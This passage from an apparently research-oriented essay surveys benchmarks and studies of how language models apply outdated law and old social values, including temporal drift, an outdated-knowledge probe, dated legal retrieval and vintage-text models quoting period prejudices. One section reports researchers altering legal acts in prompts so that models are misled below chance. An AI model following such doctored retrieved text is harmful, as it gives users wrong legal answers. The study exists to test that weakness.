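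| Test text | No replay | Half replay (α = 1/2) | Equal shares (α = 1/t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Web pages from earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Manuals for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| Manuals for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Answers to mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |

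Replaying old text helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a programming library from 1995 that appears most in earlier crawls. It hurt with PyTorch, released in 2016, because many of the replayed pages were written before its release. The best amount of old text therefore depends on how quickly a field changes. Contract law may need more replay than a tax code that a legislature rewrites every year.

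Like statutes, software manuals are released in official, dated versions. But the benchmark scores how well a model predicts the whole manual, including everything the new release left unchanged. It doesn't test whether the model would recommend a command that no longer works. Li and colleagues looked for versions of their tests that score whether answers are correct, but the results at this scale were too noisy to be useful.

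The score for earlier months is also an awkward measure for this purpose because it rewards predicting old pages well, and some of those pages state repealed rules. A model that has learned an old rule as history could get the same score as one that still applies it.

### One model for each year

Thomas and colleagues measured the effect of time on pretraining text more directly, using three large web datasets: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. Besides the changes in length and topic described earlier, they found that text became easier to compress and that its mix of parts of speech moved steadily away from the 2013 mix.

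They also converted documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averaged these for each year. The distance from the 2013 average grew almost every year. The drift within a single dataset reached roughly the distance between DCLM and Nemotron in 2013, and about half the distance between FineWeb and DCLM. AI-written text may have accelerated the drift since late 2022, but the trends began long before.

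To find out whether this drift affects models, the team trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each dataset. Every model had the same design and saw 8.2 billion tokens, so only the text differed. They then tested each model on every year. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The subtraction removes differences in how hard each year's text is to predict. Suppose a model trained on text from 2014 has a loss of 3.05 on text from 2024, and a model trained on text from 2024 has a loss of 3.00 on the same text. The excess loss is 0.05, so the older model's perplexity is about 5% higher.

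In all three datasets, excess loss was lowest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was also higher when models trained on an earlier year were tested on later text than in the reverse case. A likely reason is that later writers still discuss the past.

Another likely reason is that the years are when pages were downloaded, so a model trained on the 2024 crawl also learns from much older pages. The smaller penalty in that direction suggests that even a recent crawl may contain superseded rules.

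The smooth curve is also an average over 67 million test tokens. Thousands of individual rules could change abruptly without producing a visible step.

The same study also examined how test scores go out of date. It covered 19 open models, counting reasoning modes separately, and 12 timestamped datasets. The latest year's score predicted the next year's with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the average of all past years. In classifying scientific papers, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average over past years in each of 11 years, but Qwen3 32B in reasoning mode performed best in 10 of them. Anyone testing for outdated rules should also report results by year, because a pooled score can hide a recent failure.

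### A probe for outdated knowledge

All of these benchmarks score what a model outputs. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's internal activity also reveals that a fact has changed since the model's knowledge cutoff. Its 3,511 questions cover 1,342 facts and ask who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something in a given year. The dated answers came from Wikidata, a public database. The six models tested had at most 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

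The team called a fact "drifted" if its answer changed between a model's training cutoff and April 2026. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict drift from the model's internal activations as it began its answer. They tested the probe only on facts it had not been trained on.

The measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen drifted fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. Methods based on a model's confidence, its consistency or internal signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. Models often name a former coach as the current one with full confidence, so a method that relies on detecting doubt will miss the error.

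Two checks make the result more convincing. Including questions about years before the cutoff raised AUROC to between 0.94 and 0.98, because the year in the question helped give away the answer, so Elbadry and colleagues based their main results on later years only. They also gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher drift score at least 97.5% of the time, so the probe was responding to something about the model as well as the question.

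A much simpler method, ranking facts by how often they had changed before the cutoff, did fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.91 for the probe on the same questions. A register of laws could supply such a ranking, since some acts are amended far more often than others. When the system could check only 20% of the questions, choosing them with the probe caught 63% of the drifted facts, while choosing them by past changes caught 49%.

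The study's five answer categories matter more here than the probe. The table adds up the answers from all six models.

| Category | Did the fact change after the cutoff? | Who the model named | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | 2,615 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone whose term ended before the cutoff | 1,903 |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone whose term ended before the cutoff | 454 |
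| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | 396 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on record as a holder | 2,139 |

Most of the other 13,559 answers were wrong answers about unchanged facts that did not qualify as anachronisms.

The German tenancy rule, which has allowed objections by email since January 2025, shows why the cutoff matters. Suppose a model, asked about an objection made in 2026, says the tenant must sign a letter. If its cutoff was June 2024, the answer is obsolete-current, because that requirement was still in force when the training data ended. If its cutoff was June 2026, the same answer is an anachronism, because the amendment had been in force for almost 18 months and the training data probably covered it.

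Anachronism is therefore the category closest to a superseded regime. In five of the six models, anachronisms outnumbered stale-recall and obsolete-current answers combined. However, the count can also include answers that are too recent. The questions go back to 2010, so a model that named the 2018 coach when asked about 2014 would fall into this category too.

Elbadry and colleagues trained the probe to find changes after the cutoff, so it does not detect anachronisms. In every model, its average score for anachronisms was negative, as it was for correct answers. A developer who used it to look for repealed law would get no warning about a rule that changed well before the cutoff. The researchers name legislation as an area for future work.

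### What a good score can hide

None of these benchmarks was designed to find superseded rules, so the gaps below matter only to someone who uses the benchmarks for that purpose.

| Benchmark | What it scores | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lazaridou and colleagues | Predicting words in news and abstracts | An old rule that affects only a few words |
| Luu and colleagues | Party, publisher, topic, rating, summary and similar tasks | The model's own view of what is lawful or acceptable |
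| Yao and colleagues | Labels for photographs, patients, headlines and papers | Sudden changes, and any rule the labels don't depend on |
| Li and colleagues | Predicting words in web pages, questions and manuals | Whether the model treats an old rule as history or as current |
| Thomas and colleagues | Predicting words by year; 12 other dated tasks | Individual rules, lost in the average |
| Elbadry and colleagues | Holders of posts and owners | Rules, and changes before the cutoff |

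Suppose a model knows every current minister and coach, classifies this year's headlines correctly and predicts this year's web pages well. But when a tenant asks whether an email is enough, the model says no.

A small calculation shows how little that mistake would affect a word-prediction score. Take a 1,000-token page about tenancy law on which one token depends on the amendment. A well-updated model gives the correct token a probability of 90%. Another gives it 9%, the figure from the earlier example in which old text outweighs new text by ten to one. The second model's average loss on the page is higher by

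ln(0.90 / 0.09) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0023

This raises the model's perplexity on that page by about 0.23%. If one page in 10,000 discusses the rule, perplexity on the whole test set rises by about 0.00002%. The gaps in *Mind the Gap* were 6% to 16%.

Even a legal task can fail to measure the error. One of the 12 datasets that Thomas and colleagues used contains passages from US judgments with a citation hidden, and the model must predict whether a given earlier case is the one cited. If a court has since overruled the cited case, "yes" is still the right answer. Their patent task removes much of the effect of changes to the classification rules by labeling patents from every year with their current classification codes.

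Outdated norms are even easier to miss. The same model might advise a bank clerk to resign when she marries, but a topic test would not reveal this, because a headline about working wives belongs under the same topic whatever advice the model gives.

Hate speech detection looks more promising because what people regard as hateful depends on norms, but the results in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) probably don't reflect changing norms. Ushio and Camacho-Collados compared models trained only on older tweets with models whose training data also included tweets from the test period. Training only on older tweets lowered performance by 4.5 points on hate speech, more than on any of the other four tasks. But the test tweets came from just 11 days in March 2015, immediately after the training period, and norms are unlikely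 to have changed in that time. They point instead to the events and celebrities that people were tweeting about.

### What a suitable benchmark would contain

A benchmark for superseded rules should be built from a register of changes, with questions about the same facts before and after each change. The German amendment would provide the first three items in this table.

| Item | Correct answer | Error it detects |
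|---|---|---|
| A tenant objects by email in November 2024 | Not valid | Applying the new rule to old facts |
| A tenant objects by email in November 2025 | Valid | Applying the old rule to new facts |
| A tenant asks about email without giving a date | Valid | Treating the old rule as the default |
| The same question before and after a wording change | The same both times | Treating every amendment as a new rule |
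| The same question at two dates under an unchanged rule | The same both times | Assuming that old law must be outdated |

The first two items should count as a pair, with credit only if the model answers both correctly. A model that always applies the newest rule would get half of these questions right but none of the pairs. Items on wording changes and unchanged rules need separate scores because they measure false alarms.

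The changes should come from well before the model's cutoff, so that its training data is likely to contain both the old and new versions. They should include sudden changes, which Yao and colleagues avoided, and reversals such as the one in US abortion law. The benchmark should also balance the dates, or a model could learn that a recent year usually means a changed answer. If a developer trains on some of the items, the test should use different rules, just as Elbadry and colleagues tested their probe on new facts.

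Questions about norms, like training examples, should avoid the disputed years around each change. They should also separate description from advice. One question could be what most Americans thought of interracial marriage in 1968, and another could be a request for help planning an interracial wedding today. A good model would describe the old disapproval accurately in the first answer and not assume it in the second. Graders would need to apply the earlier distinction between asserting a norm and reporting it.

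The precision of a benchmark score also depends on the number of test pairs. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with 400 independent pairs and about 15 with 40. To measure the effect of reweighting, a developer would train a small model twice, changing only the training weights on the flagged documents, and compare the two scores on the same pairs.

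## Testing whether a model applies outdated law

Paired questions that place the same facts before and after an amendment can show that a model answers wrongly for one of the dates, but not why. The model may never have learned the correct version of the law, may have learned it but default to another, or may have followed a wrong version that a search tool returned. Asking the same questions under different conditions helps distinguish these causes.

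### One question, three runs

One case in Prior and colleagues' German benchmark is set in March 2017. A police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample, although a judge is available. The order was unlawful because section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure then required a judge's approval unless waiting would endanger the investigation. Since 24 August 2017, police have been able to order these samples themselves in drink-driving cases. A matched question would move the stop to 2018, and a control question would use a rule that has not changed.

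The developer then asks each question in three ways:

1. From memory. The model receives only the question and the date.
2. With the text supplied. The prompt also contains section 81a as it stood in March 2017.
3. With search. The model has to find the section itself.

| From memory | Text supplied | With search | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Missing knowledge or a wrong default, which search corrects |
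| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The model didn't search, or found the wrong version |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model can't apply the rule to the facts |
| Right | Right | Wrong | A search result displaced a correct answer |

Answers vary from run to run, so each question needs several attempts.

The grader should compare every answer with the law in force on the stated date, and mark the reasoning as well as the outcome, because many legal questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. On 115 German questions about amendments too recent for its training data, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time from memory, but its reasoning was never fully correct. The grader should also record which version of the law a wrong answer matches, since an answer that follows the repealed rule is evidence that the model applied outdated law, while an invented rule is not.

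Developers often use a language model to grade answers, but the grader may share the error it is meant to detect. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) avoided this by using a program to check each answer for the right article number and figure. That works for a tax rate but not for a legal argument. Prior and colleagues used a model to grade answers and had a legal expert mark 192 of them as well. The model and the expert agreed well overall (a kappa of 0.75) but less well on whether the answer relied on the right provisions (0.55).

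### What 53 legal benchmarks record

Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions for the information that such a test needs.

| Information | Benchmarks with it in full | In part |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes cited in the reference answers | 20 | 24 |
| A date for each item | 10 | 15 |
| The version of the statute | 9 | 1 |
| The date of the statute text used | 10 | 5 |

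They conclude that none of the 53 benchmarks grades a model on whether it uses the right version of the law. This seems too strong for some of the newest ones. Huang and colleagues' benchmark of Chinese judgments, which is among the 53, counts a provision as correct only if the model also picks the right version. Prior and colleagues' German benchmark, also among them, scores the version separately. The conclusion is more convincing for older, general benchmarks. Five of the nine benchmarks that record versions come from recent studies of time in law.

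An unversioned benchmark also goes out of date as the law changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues' earlier Thai benchmark used the statutes of 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in its main part no longer matched current law, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. A model that had learned the new text could lose marks for using it. For the tax part, the team had used only rulings that matched the latest Revenue Code, which kept the answers current but left just 50 questions.

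### The cost of the wrong text in Thai cases

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models on all 1,670 cases in their new benchmark. Each prompt contained the facts, the decision date and the sections that the court had relied on. One run used those sections as they stood on the decision date, and another used the current text. Three other language models marked each answer from 0 to 10 on the Thai Bar Council's rubric, which allows at most 4 points for a wrong verdict. The final score was the median of the three marks.

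The team also let the models search for the law themselves, once in a database of current statutes and once in a database filtered by the decision date. The table shows how many more points the models scored with the law in force on that date than with today's law.

| Law cited in the case | Cases | Gain with text supplied | Gain with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
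| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

Among the amended cases, using today's text lowered the score by 0.45 points where the rule had changed, but did not lower it where only the wording had changed. This is good evidence that the loss comes from the change in the law rather than from unfamiliar phrasing.

The larger loss on repealed law, 0.79 points, has a different cause. A repealed section has no current text, so the models had to answer without it. The loss therefore measures the effect of missing law rather than misleading law.

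A test that scored only verdicts would have missed most of the gain from giving the models the law in force, because most of it came from better reasoning in answers that reached the right verdict with either text. Agreement with the court rose from 57.6% to 59.2% on amended law and from 53.9% to 58.4% on repealed law. Checking section numbers would not have helped much either, because the models cited nearly the same sections with both texts.

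Searching the dated database recovered only part of the loss because the models often failed to find the right sections. Searches found the court's sections 48% of the time in the dated database and 40% in the current one. Muse Glimmer 30B, which searched often, gained 1.51 points on repealed law from the dated database. Several smaller models rarely or never searched, and most of them gained nothing.

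In these experiments, the prompt or the database contains the wrong version of the law, which is always the newer one. The experiments don't test whether old law outweighs new law in a model's parameters, so they are not evidence for the problem that reweighting is meant to fix.

### What answers from memory add

Testing models from memory comes closer to measuring that problem. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also ran 33 models on 500 held-out cases, giving them only the question and the decision date. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score from memory, 7.40 out of 10. It scored 7.78 with dated search and 8.04 when given the court's sections. Open-weight models scored between 0.95 and 3.92 from memory.

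The models' citations show how much law they had learned. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited from memory, while 53% of the sections cited by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model, did not exist. A wrong answer from a model that invents half its citations is weak evidence that it has retained an old rule.

Even a high overall score can hide outdated law. Suppose that using the wrong version costs as much from memory as it does when the prompt contains it. Across the full benchmark, a model that always applied today's law would then lose on average

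(759 × 0.25 + 424 × 0.79) / 1,670 ≈ 0.31 points

A loss of that size could lower a model's rank, but a developer could not identify the cause from the overall score. The developer would need separate scores for changed and unchanged law, and would have to check which version of the law each wrong answer followed.

Huang and colleagues found that models tested on the Chinese judgments tend to apply the 2021 Civil Code to earlier events. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors came from citing the Code where an earlier statute applied. The reverse error never exceeded 14%.

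The models had learned the earlier law. They correctly answered 88 to 100% of 50 questions about whether a provision came from the Code or the statute it replaced, and scored above 80% on 16 questions about when each version applies. But they rarely used this knowledge when deciding a case.

A short reminder to consider when events happened and whether the new law applied to them retroactively raised scores on old-law cases, although it did not say which version to choose. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from about 0.14 to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4 rose from 0.24 to 0.42 at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only to about 0.1. A model answering from memory can therefore default to the wrong version of the law even when it knows the right one, so a developer should try such a reminder before retraining.

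*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a second Chinese benchmark, shows that models score much higher when checking whether a given version of a statute was in force than when naming the version themselves. It gave eight models the name of a statute and a date, and asked which version was then in force. The best model was right 61% of the time. When the question named a version and asked only whether it was in force on the date, the best score was 93%, although guessing would give about 50%. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's score on that yes-or-no question from 67% to 91% but did not help it name the version. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned a statute's history should therefore ask it to supply the version, not just confirm one.

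### Do old judgments explain the Indian errors?

John and colleagues attribute the Indian assistants' errors on the 2018 amendments to "precedent overfitting", the influence of the many earlier judgments. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten on each topic in their test. The last topic includes court orders to carry out a contract, the area the amendments changed.

| Topic | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
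|---|---|---|---|
| Offer and acceptance | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Capacity and consent | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Consideration and lawful purpose | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Discharge and frustration | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Damages and contract terms | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Specific relief and the 2018 amendments | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The explanation is plausible, and it matches the simple arithmetic of training weights, but the data barely supports it.

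Scores were already falling before the questions on the 2018 amendments. Each assistant got only one more answer wrong on the amendments than on damages, where the law had not changed. The later topics may be harder. The sample is also tiny, so the 95% confidence interval for 7 correct answers out of 10 runs from about 35% to 93%.

Not all ten cases test the amendments. One, which John and colleagues label a control, is about whether time is essential in property sales, and another relies on a 1954 Supreme Court decision. A third concerns whether the 2018 amendments apply to earlier contracts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they did not, then recalled that ruling in 2024. The expected answer was that the law remained uncertain, although the assistants had been prompted to give a "definitive verdict".

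The two errors the paper describes in detail don't fit this explanation well. Meta AI treated the question about earlier contracts as settled and missed the 2024 recall. Both rulings came after the amendments, so the many judgments from before 2018 are unlikely to have caused this error. Perplexity invented a seven-day period in which a seller could fix a breach, when the amended act requires the buyer to give at least 30 days' written notice before paying someone else to do the work. The seven-day period isn't a rule from the old law, and it may have come from a web page that Perplexity found.

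The assistants' stated confidence was a poor warning of errors. Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for all 19 of its wrong answers, ChatGPT for 4 of its 7, and Perplexity for 9 of its 14.

A better test of precedent overfitting would use pairs of questions that differ only in whether the breach happened before or after the amendments took effect, and check whether the wrong answers follow the old rule. Training an open model twice, once with less weight on the old judgments, would then show whether those judgments cause the errors.

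### A withdrawn rule in medicine

Vladika and colleagues tested eight models on medical questions. According to a summary by Prior and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply on questions that required up-to-date conclusions, and the models often gave outdated ones. But these conclusions changed as research accumulated, not because an official body withdrew a rule.

Kidney-function estimates would allow a closer comparison with law. A widely used equation from 2009 gave Black patients estimates about 16% higher than those for other patients with the same age, sex and blood test result. In 2021, US kidney specialists replaced it with an equation that does not use race. A tester could describe the same patient to a model twice, changing only the recorded race, and ask for an estimate each time. If the estimates differed by about 16%, the model would probably be using the 2009 equation.

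### How well search repairs the answer

Retrieval means finding relevant text and adding it to the prompt. Prior and colleagues compared ordinary web search with two systems that identified the date in the question and then searched only the provisions in force on that date. The table gives the share of questions with a fully correct outcome. The last column shows a range where the two date-based systems had different results.

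| Model | Law the question requires | From memory | Web search | Dated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than the training data | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than the training data | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | An earlier version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An earlier version | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | An earlier version | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

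The scores from memory are probably too low. The models had been instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but this run included no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of its 113 questions. The instruction doesn't explain why dated retrieval also beat web search for every model.

Web search tends to return current law. On questions that required an earlier version of the law, models with web search scored about 0.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. The other methods showed no significant difference between the two periods. When the researchers removed the date filter from their own system, its accuracy dropped substantially.

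Cymbler and colleagues found an even larger benefit in French tax law. Their database holds 32,436 versions of tax provisions, including 94 of article 81 of the tax code. Successive versions may differ by only one figure, so a search by meaning can't reliably tell them apart. For example, article 219 sets the standard rate of corporate tax, which fell in stages from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022.

On 209 questions, eleven models averaged 3.0% accuracy from memory, 2.7% with current text and 98.3% with dated retrieval. The two low scores largely reflect how the questions were chosen. Selection excluded any question that one of the models had answered from memory in four attempts, and almost every question whose answer still appeared in the current text. The 98.3% is more informative, but 175 of the questions named the article, which made it much easier to find. The Thai models had to work out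 the relevant sections from the facts, and dated search found only about half of those sections.

Retrieval also depends on the accuracy of the database, because models tend to rely on what it returns. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) tested seven models on 1,127 four-option questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models scored 44 to 71% from memory and 68 to 98% with the two acts in the prompt. The researchers then altered the acts to support a wrong answer, for instance by changing a date or the relationship between the acts. Scores fell to between 13% and 32%, and six of the seven models did worse than guessing, although the prompt allowed them to disregard misleading text.

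Molfetta and colleagues argue that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine, but four of the seven models scored lower on altered medical text than on altered legal text. The altered acts were written to mislead and were not real superseded law, so an ordinary old version would probably lower scores less. Still, a wrong end date in a database could cause a model to give a wrong answer where it would have been right from memory.

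### What retraining and retrieval can each repair

Retraining changes what a model answers by default, while dated retrieval gives it the right text for a particular question.

| Problem | Retraining | Dated retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| The law changed after the knowledge cutoff | Helps only with newer data | Helps if the database is current |
| The model applies the wrong version for a stated date | Can help, through dated examples | Helps if the search finds the right section |
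| The question gives no date | Can make current law the default | Helps if the system assumes today's date |
| The case involves several dates | Can teach which event decides the version | Needs the deciding date first |
| The model doesn't use its search tool | Can teach it to search | No help unless the system searches automatically |
| The rule is a social norm | Can change the default | Has no official text to find |

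For legal questions with a clear date, the evidence for dated retrieval is much stronger. A new amendment needs only a new entry in the database, and the old version remains available for old cases. Akarajaradwong and colleagues advise developers to keep repealed provisions in the database and have the search system filter by date instead of asking the model to choose the version.

However, a filter can't determine which date matters. Huang and colleagues give the example of a guarantee made in 2016 that led to a judgment in 2023, two years after the Civil Code took effect. The system has to identify the guarantee as the deciding event, then check whether an exception lets the newer law apply anyway. A search that used the date of the judgment would return the wrong law.

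The evidence on retraining is indirect. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested nine models that developers had trained further on Thai or legal text, and compared each with its original version or a close relative. When answering from memory, the further-trained models scored between 0.22 points lower and 0.57 points higher. By comparison, dated search raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score by 2.60 points. The developers had not trained any of the nine to correct superseded law, so these results don't show that careful reweighting would fail.

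Further training can also change how often a model uses retrieval. OpenThai 2.0 Legal stopped using the search tool, which its original version had called about three times per case, and its score in the search runs fell by 0.58 points. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal searched more after its legal training and gained 0.63 points in those runs, even though its score from memory fell slightly. A developer who retrains a model to remove old law should therefore repeat both the search runs and the questions from memory.

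## Testing whether a model keeps outdated values

Without dated statutes to check against, a developer who worries about old norms has to infer from a model's answers which values it applies.

### Describing a value and holding it

A tester has to separate describing an old norm from applying it today, as with the earlier questions about interracial marriage. Researchers can treat a model as holding a value if its verdicts, advice and choices follow that value when the prompt doesn't ask about another time or place. The questions in the table all concern the same old norm but test different things.

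| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| What did most Americans in 1936 think of married women who worked? | Describing a past value |
| What do most Americans think of it now? | Describing a current value |
| Is it right for a married woman to take a job if her husband can support her? | Judging when asked directly |
| Which of these two applicants should the bank hire? | Judging in practice |

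For the hiring question, a tester would write two equally strong applications, mention an upcoming wedding in one, and count how often the model prefers the one without it. A model could give the modern answer when asked directly and still reject the woman who mentions her wedding.

The form of a moral question can change the answer too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 23 model configurations with logically equivalent versions of the same questions. In every configuration, some feature of the form, such as the order of the options, shifted the verdict. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna would have passed a simple check that reverses the question, yet it still leaned towards whichever verdict was affirmative. A tester needs several forms of each question, because a bias towards saying yes could otherwise be mistaken for an outdated value.

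### Models trained only on old text

Vintage models give the clearest evidence that old text can pass on old values, because their training data contains little modern text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The developers also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

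Training Talkie's base model to hold conversations introduced some modern influence. The first sample answers came from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old books, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged Talkie's replies during further training, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in the synthetic chats for the last stage. Levine and colleagues accept that this feedback "inevitably shapes" Talkie's behaviour anachronistically. After such training, a smaller version of the model answered in listicles.

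*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) collected Talkie's verdicts on twelve moral subjects. The team began with about 420 candidate survey questions, including Gallup polls first run between 1935 and 1969, and added 44 from the US General Social Survey. They kept a question only if it asked for an evaluation and made sense both for a model from 1930 and for a reader today. This excluded factual questions, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, and behavioural ones, such as whether the respondent had been to church that week. Forty-one questions remained, and the team chose eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey.

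The twelve questions concern married women's paid work, contraception, abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, smacking children, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for guns, and the employment of an openly gay teacher. The researchers rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence without moral vocabulary, such as "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is". The model completed each sentence 25 times, giving a one-word judgement and then a reason. When choosing a representative completion, the team gave priority to the side that appeared most often.

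Talkie's completions described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage" and supported the death penalty for murder, a crime "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". One completion described smacking a child who misbehaves as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", but the completions on smacking and euthanasia were split between the two sides. GPT-5.5's completions of the same sentences took the opposite side on ten of the twelve subjects.

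The match with old surveys is weaker. Talkie's verdicts matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup subjects. Coin flips would match at least five of the eight 36% of the time. One comparison is doubtful because the 1962 abortion poll covered a specific case, while Talkie's verdict was on abortion in general. Gallup began polling in 1935, after Talkie's training data ends, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed in the meantime.

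The contrast with GPT-5.5 is more striking but harder to interpret. The team drew the four General Social Survey questions from a pool it had built by looking for large changes in opinion, so some disagreement was likely. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a position in 94 of 300 trial completions, and the researchers then restricted it to two verdicts. The models differ in size and post-training as well as in the age of their training text. Yakura and colleagues suggest the modern twin as a fairer comparison but did not run it. Their paper also describes Talkie as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another, so it is hard to say what Talkie's verdicts show about post-training.

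The main experiment used these completions with 240 people. Those who interacted with Talkie became less likely to think that people a century ago valued morality more than people do now.

*Wieszcz-XIX* shows how much the prompt matters. Its three models of pre-1918 Polish have 47, 107 and 349 million parameters. Prompted with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the two larger models both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic report and invented the numbers, placing 700,000 foreign Jews in a province where it had put the total Jewish population at 82,000.

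A phrase like that asks for the prejudice, so *Wieszcz-XIX* also measured what happens without one. The largest model continued 2,577 neutral passages, and 320 of its continuations (12.4%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. A person read 32 of these, chosen at random, and judged 3 to be prejudiced. Multiplying the two rates gives

0.124 × 3/32 ≈ 1.2%

of all continuations. With only 32 read, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. Five current language models also judged a slightly earlier set of these continuations, and the share they called prejudiced differed by a factor of 6.3 between the strictest and the most lenient.

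Liu likewise warns that the Chinese vintage model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. A general assistant learns from far more recent text than any of these models, so old text could affect it much less.

### Fine-tuning a modern model on old novels

Adding old text to a modern model comes closer to that situation. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) assembled BookPAGE, a collection of 593 works of fiction from 1950 to 2019. They fine-tuned language models on the books of each decade and gave them all the same kinds of prompts.

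Women held 8% of leadership roles in the 1950s models' output and 22% in the 2010s models' output. In between, the share dropped to 4% before jumping to 12% in the 1990s. References to same-sex relationships rose from none in the 1980s to 10% in the 2000s. But models trained on newer books were not always more tolerant. Negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26% to 38% in the 2000s, which the researchers link to the attacks of September 2001.

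Comparing versions of a model trained on books from different decades can show that the books affect its answers. If every version starts from the same model and answers the same prompts, the architecture and earlier training can't explain why the 1950s version differs from the 2010s version. Madhusudan and colleagues therefore conclude that the biases come mainly from the books.

But the method can't show how much the same novels would matter in a large pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning trains the model on them last, so no later text dilutes their effect. In pretraining, 85 novels from the 1950s would be a tiny fraction of the text and mixed with newer documents. The size of the effect may also depend on the procedure, since *ProgressGym*'s century models reflected historical trends in values only weakly.

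Depicting a practice does not necessarily mean endorsing it. A novel set in a 1950s bank may have no women managers because the author approved of that, because the author was attacking the practice, or because such banks had none. A model that has learned to write similar scenes could still recommend a woman for promotion, so a tester would give each decade's model the hiring question as well as the story prompts. With about 85 books per decade, a change in genre or in the mix of authors could also affect the results. The tester should therefore train several versions of each model on different samples from the same decade.

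### How current models describe changing societies

General-purpose models have learned from old and new text together. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compares four of them with the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world many of the same questions since the 1980s. The comparison covers 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023.

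The researchers asked the models to estimate what share of a country's population would choose each answer to ten questions, on subjects such as national pride and the qualities that children should learn. They averaged the estimates from ten attempts, put the survey and model answers on the same scale, and combined each set into a position on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance, gender equality and participation.

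When a question named the country but no year, the models placed countries fairly close to their latest survey result. The average error was 0.15 to 0.24 units, on a map where the typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre. The researchers then looked for each model's implicit anchor, the past survey date whose results best match its answer when no year is named. If m is the model's position for a country and s(t) is the survey position in year t,

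anchor = the year t that minimises the distance between m and s(t)

lag = year of the latest survey − anchor

For example, if a country was surveyed in 2001, 2012 and 2018 and the model's answer is closest to the 2012 result, the lag is six years. The averages below cover the 36 countries whose values had measurably changed.

| Model | Average lag | Countries where the latest survey fits best | Share of real change captured | Shift towards self-expression |
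|---|---|---|---|---|
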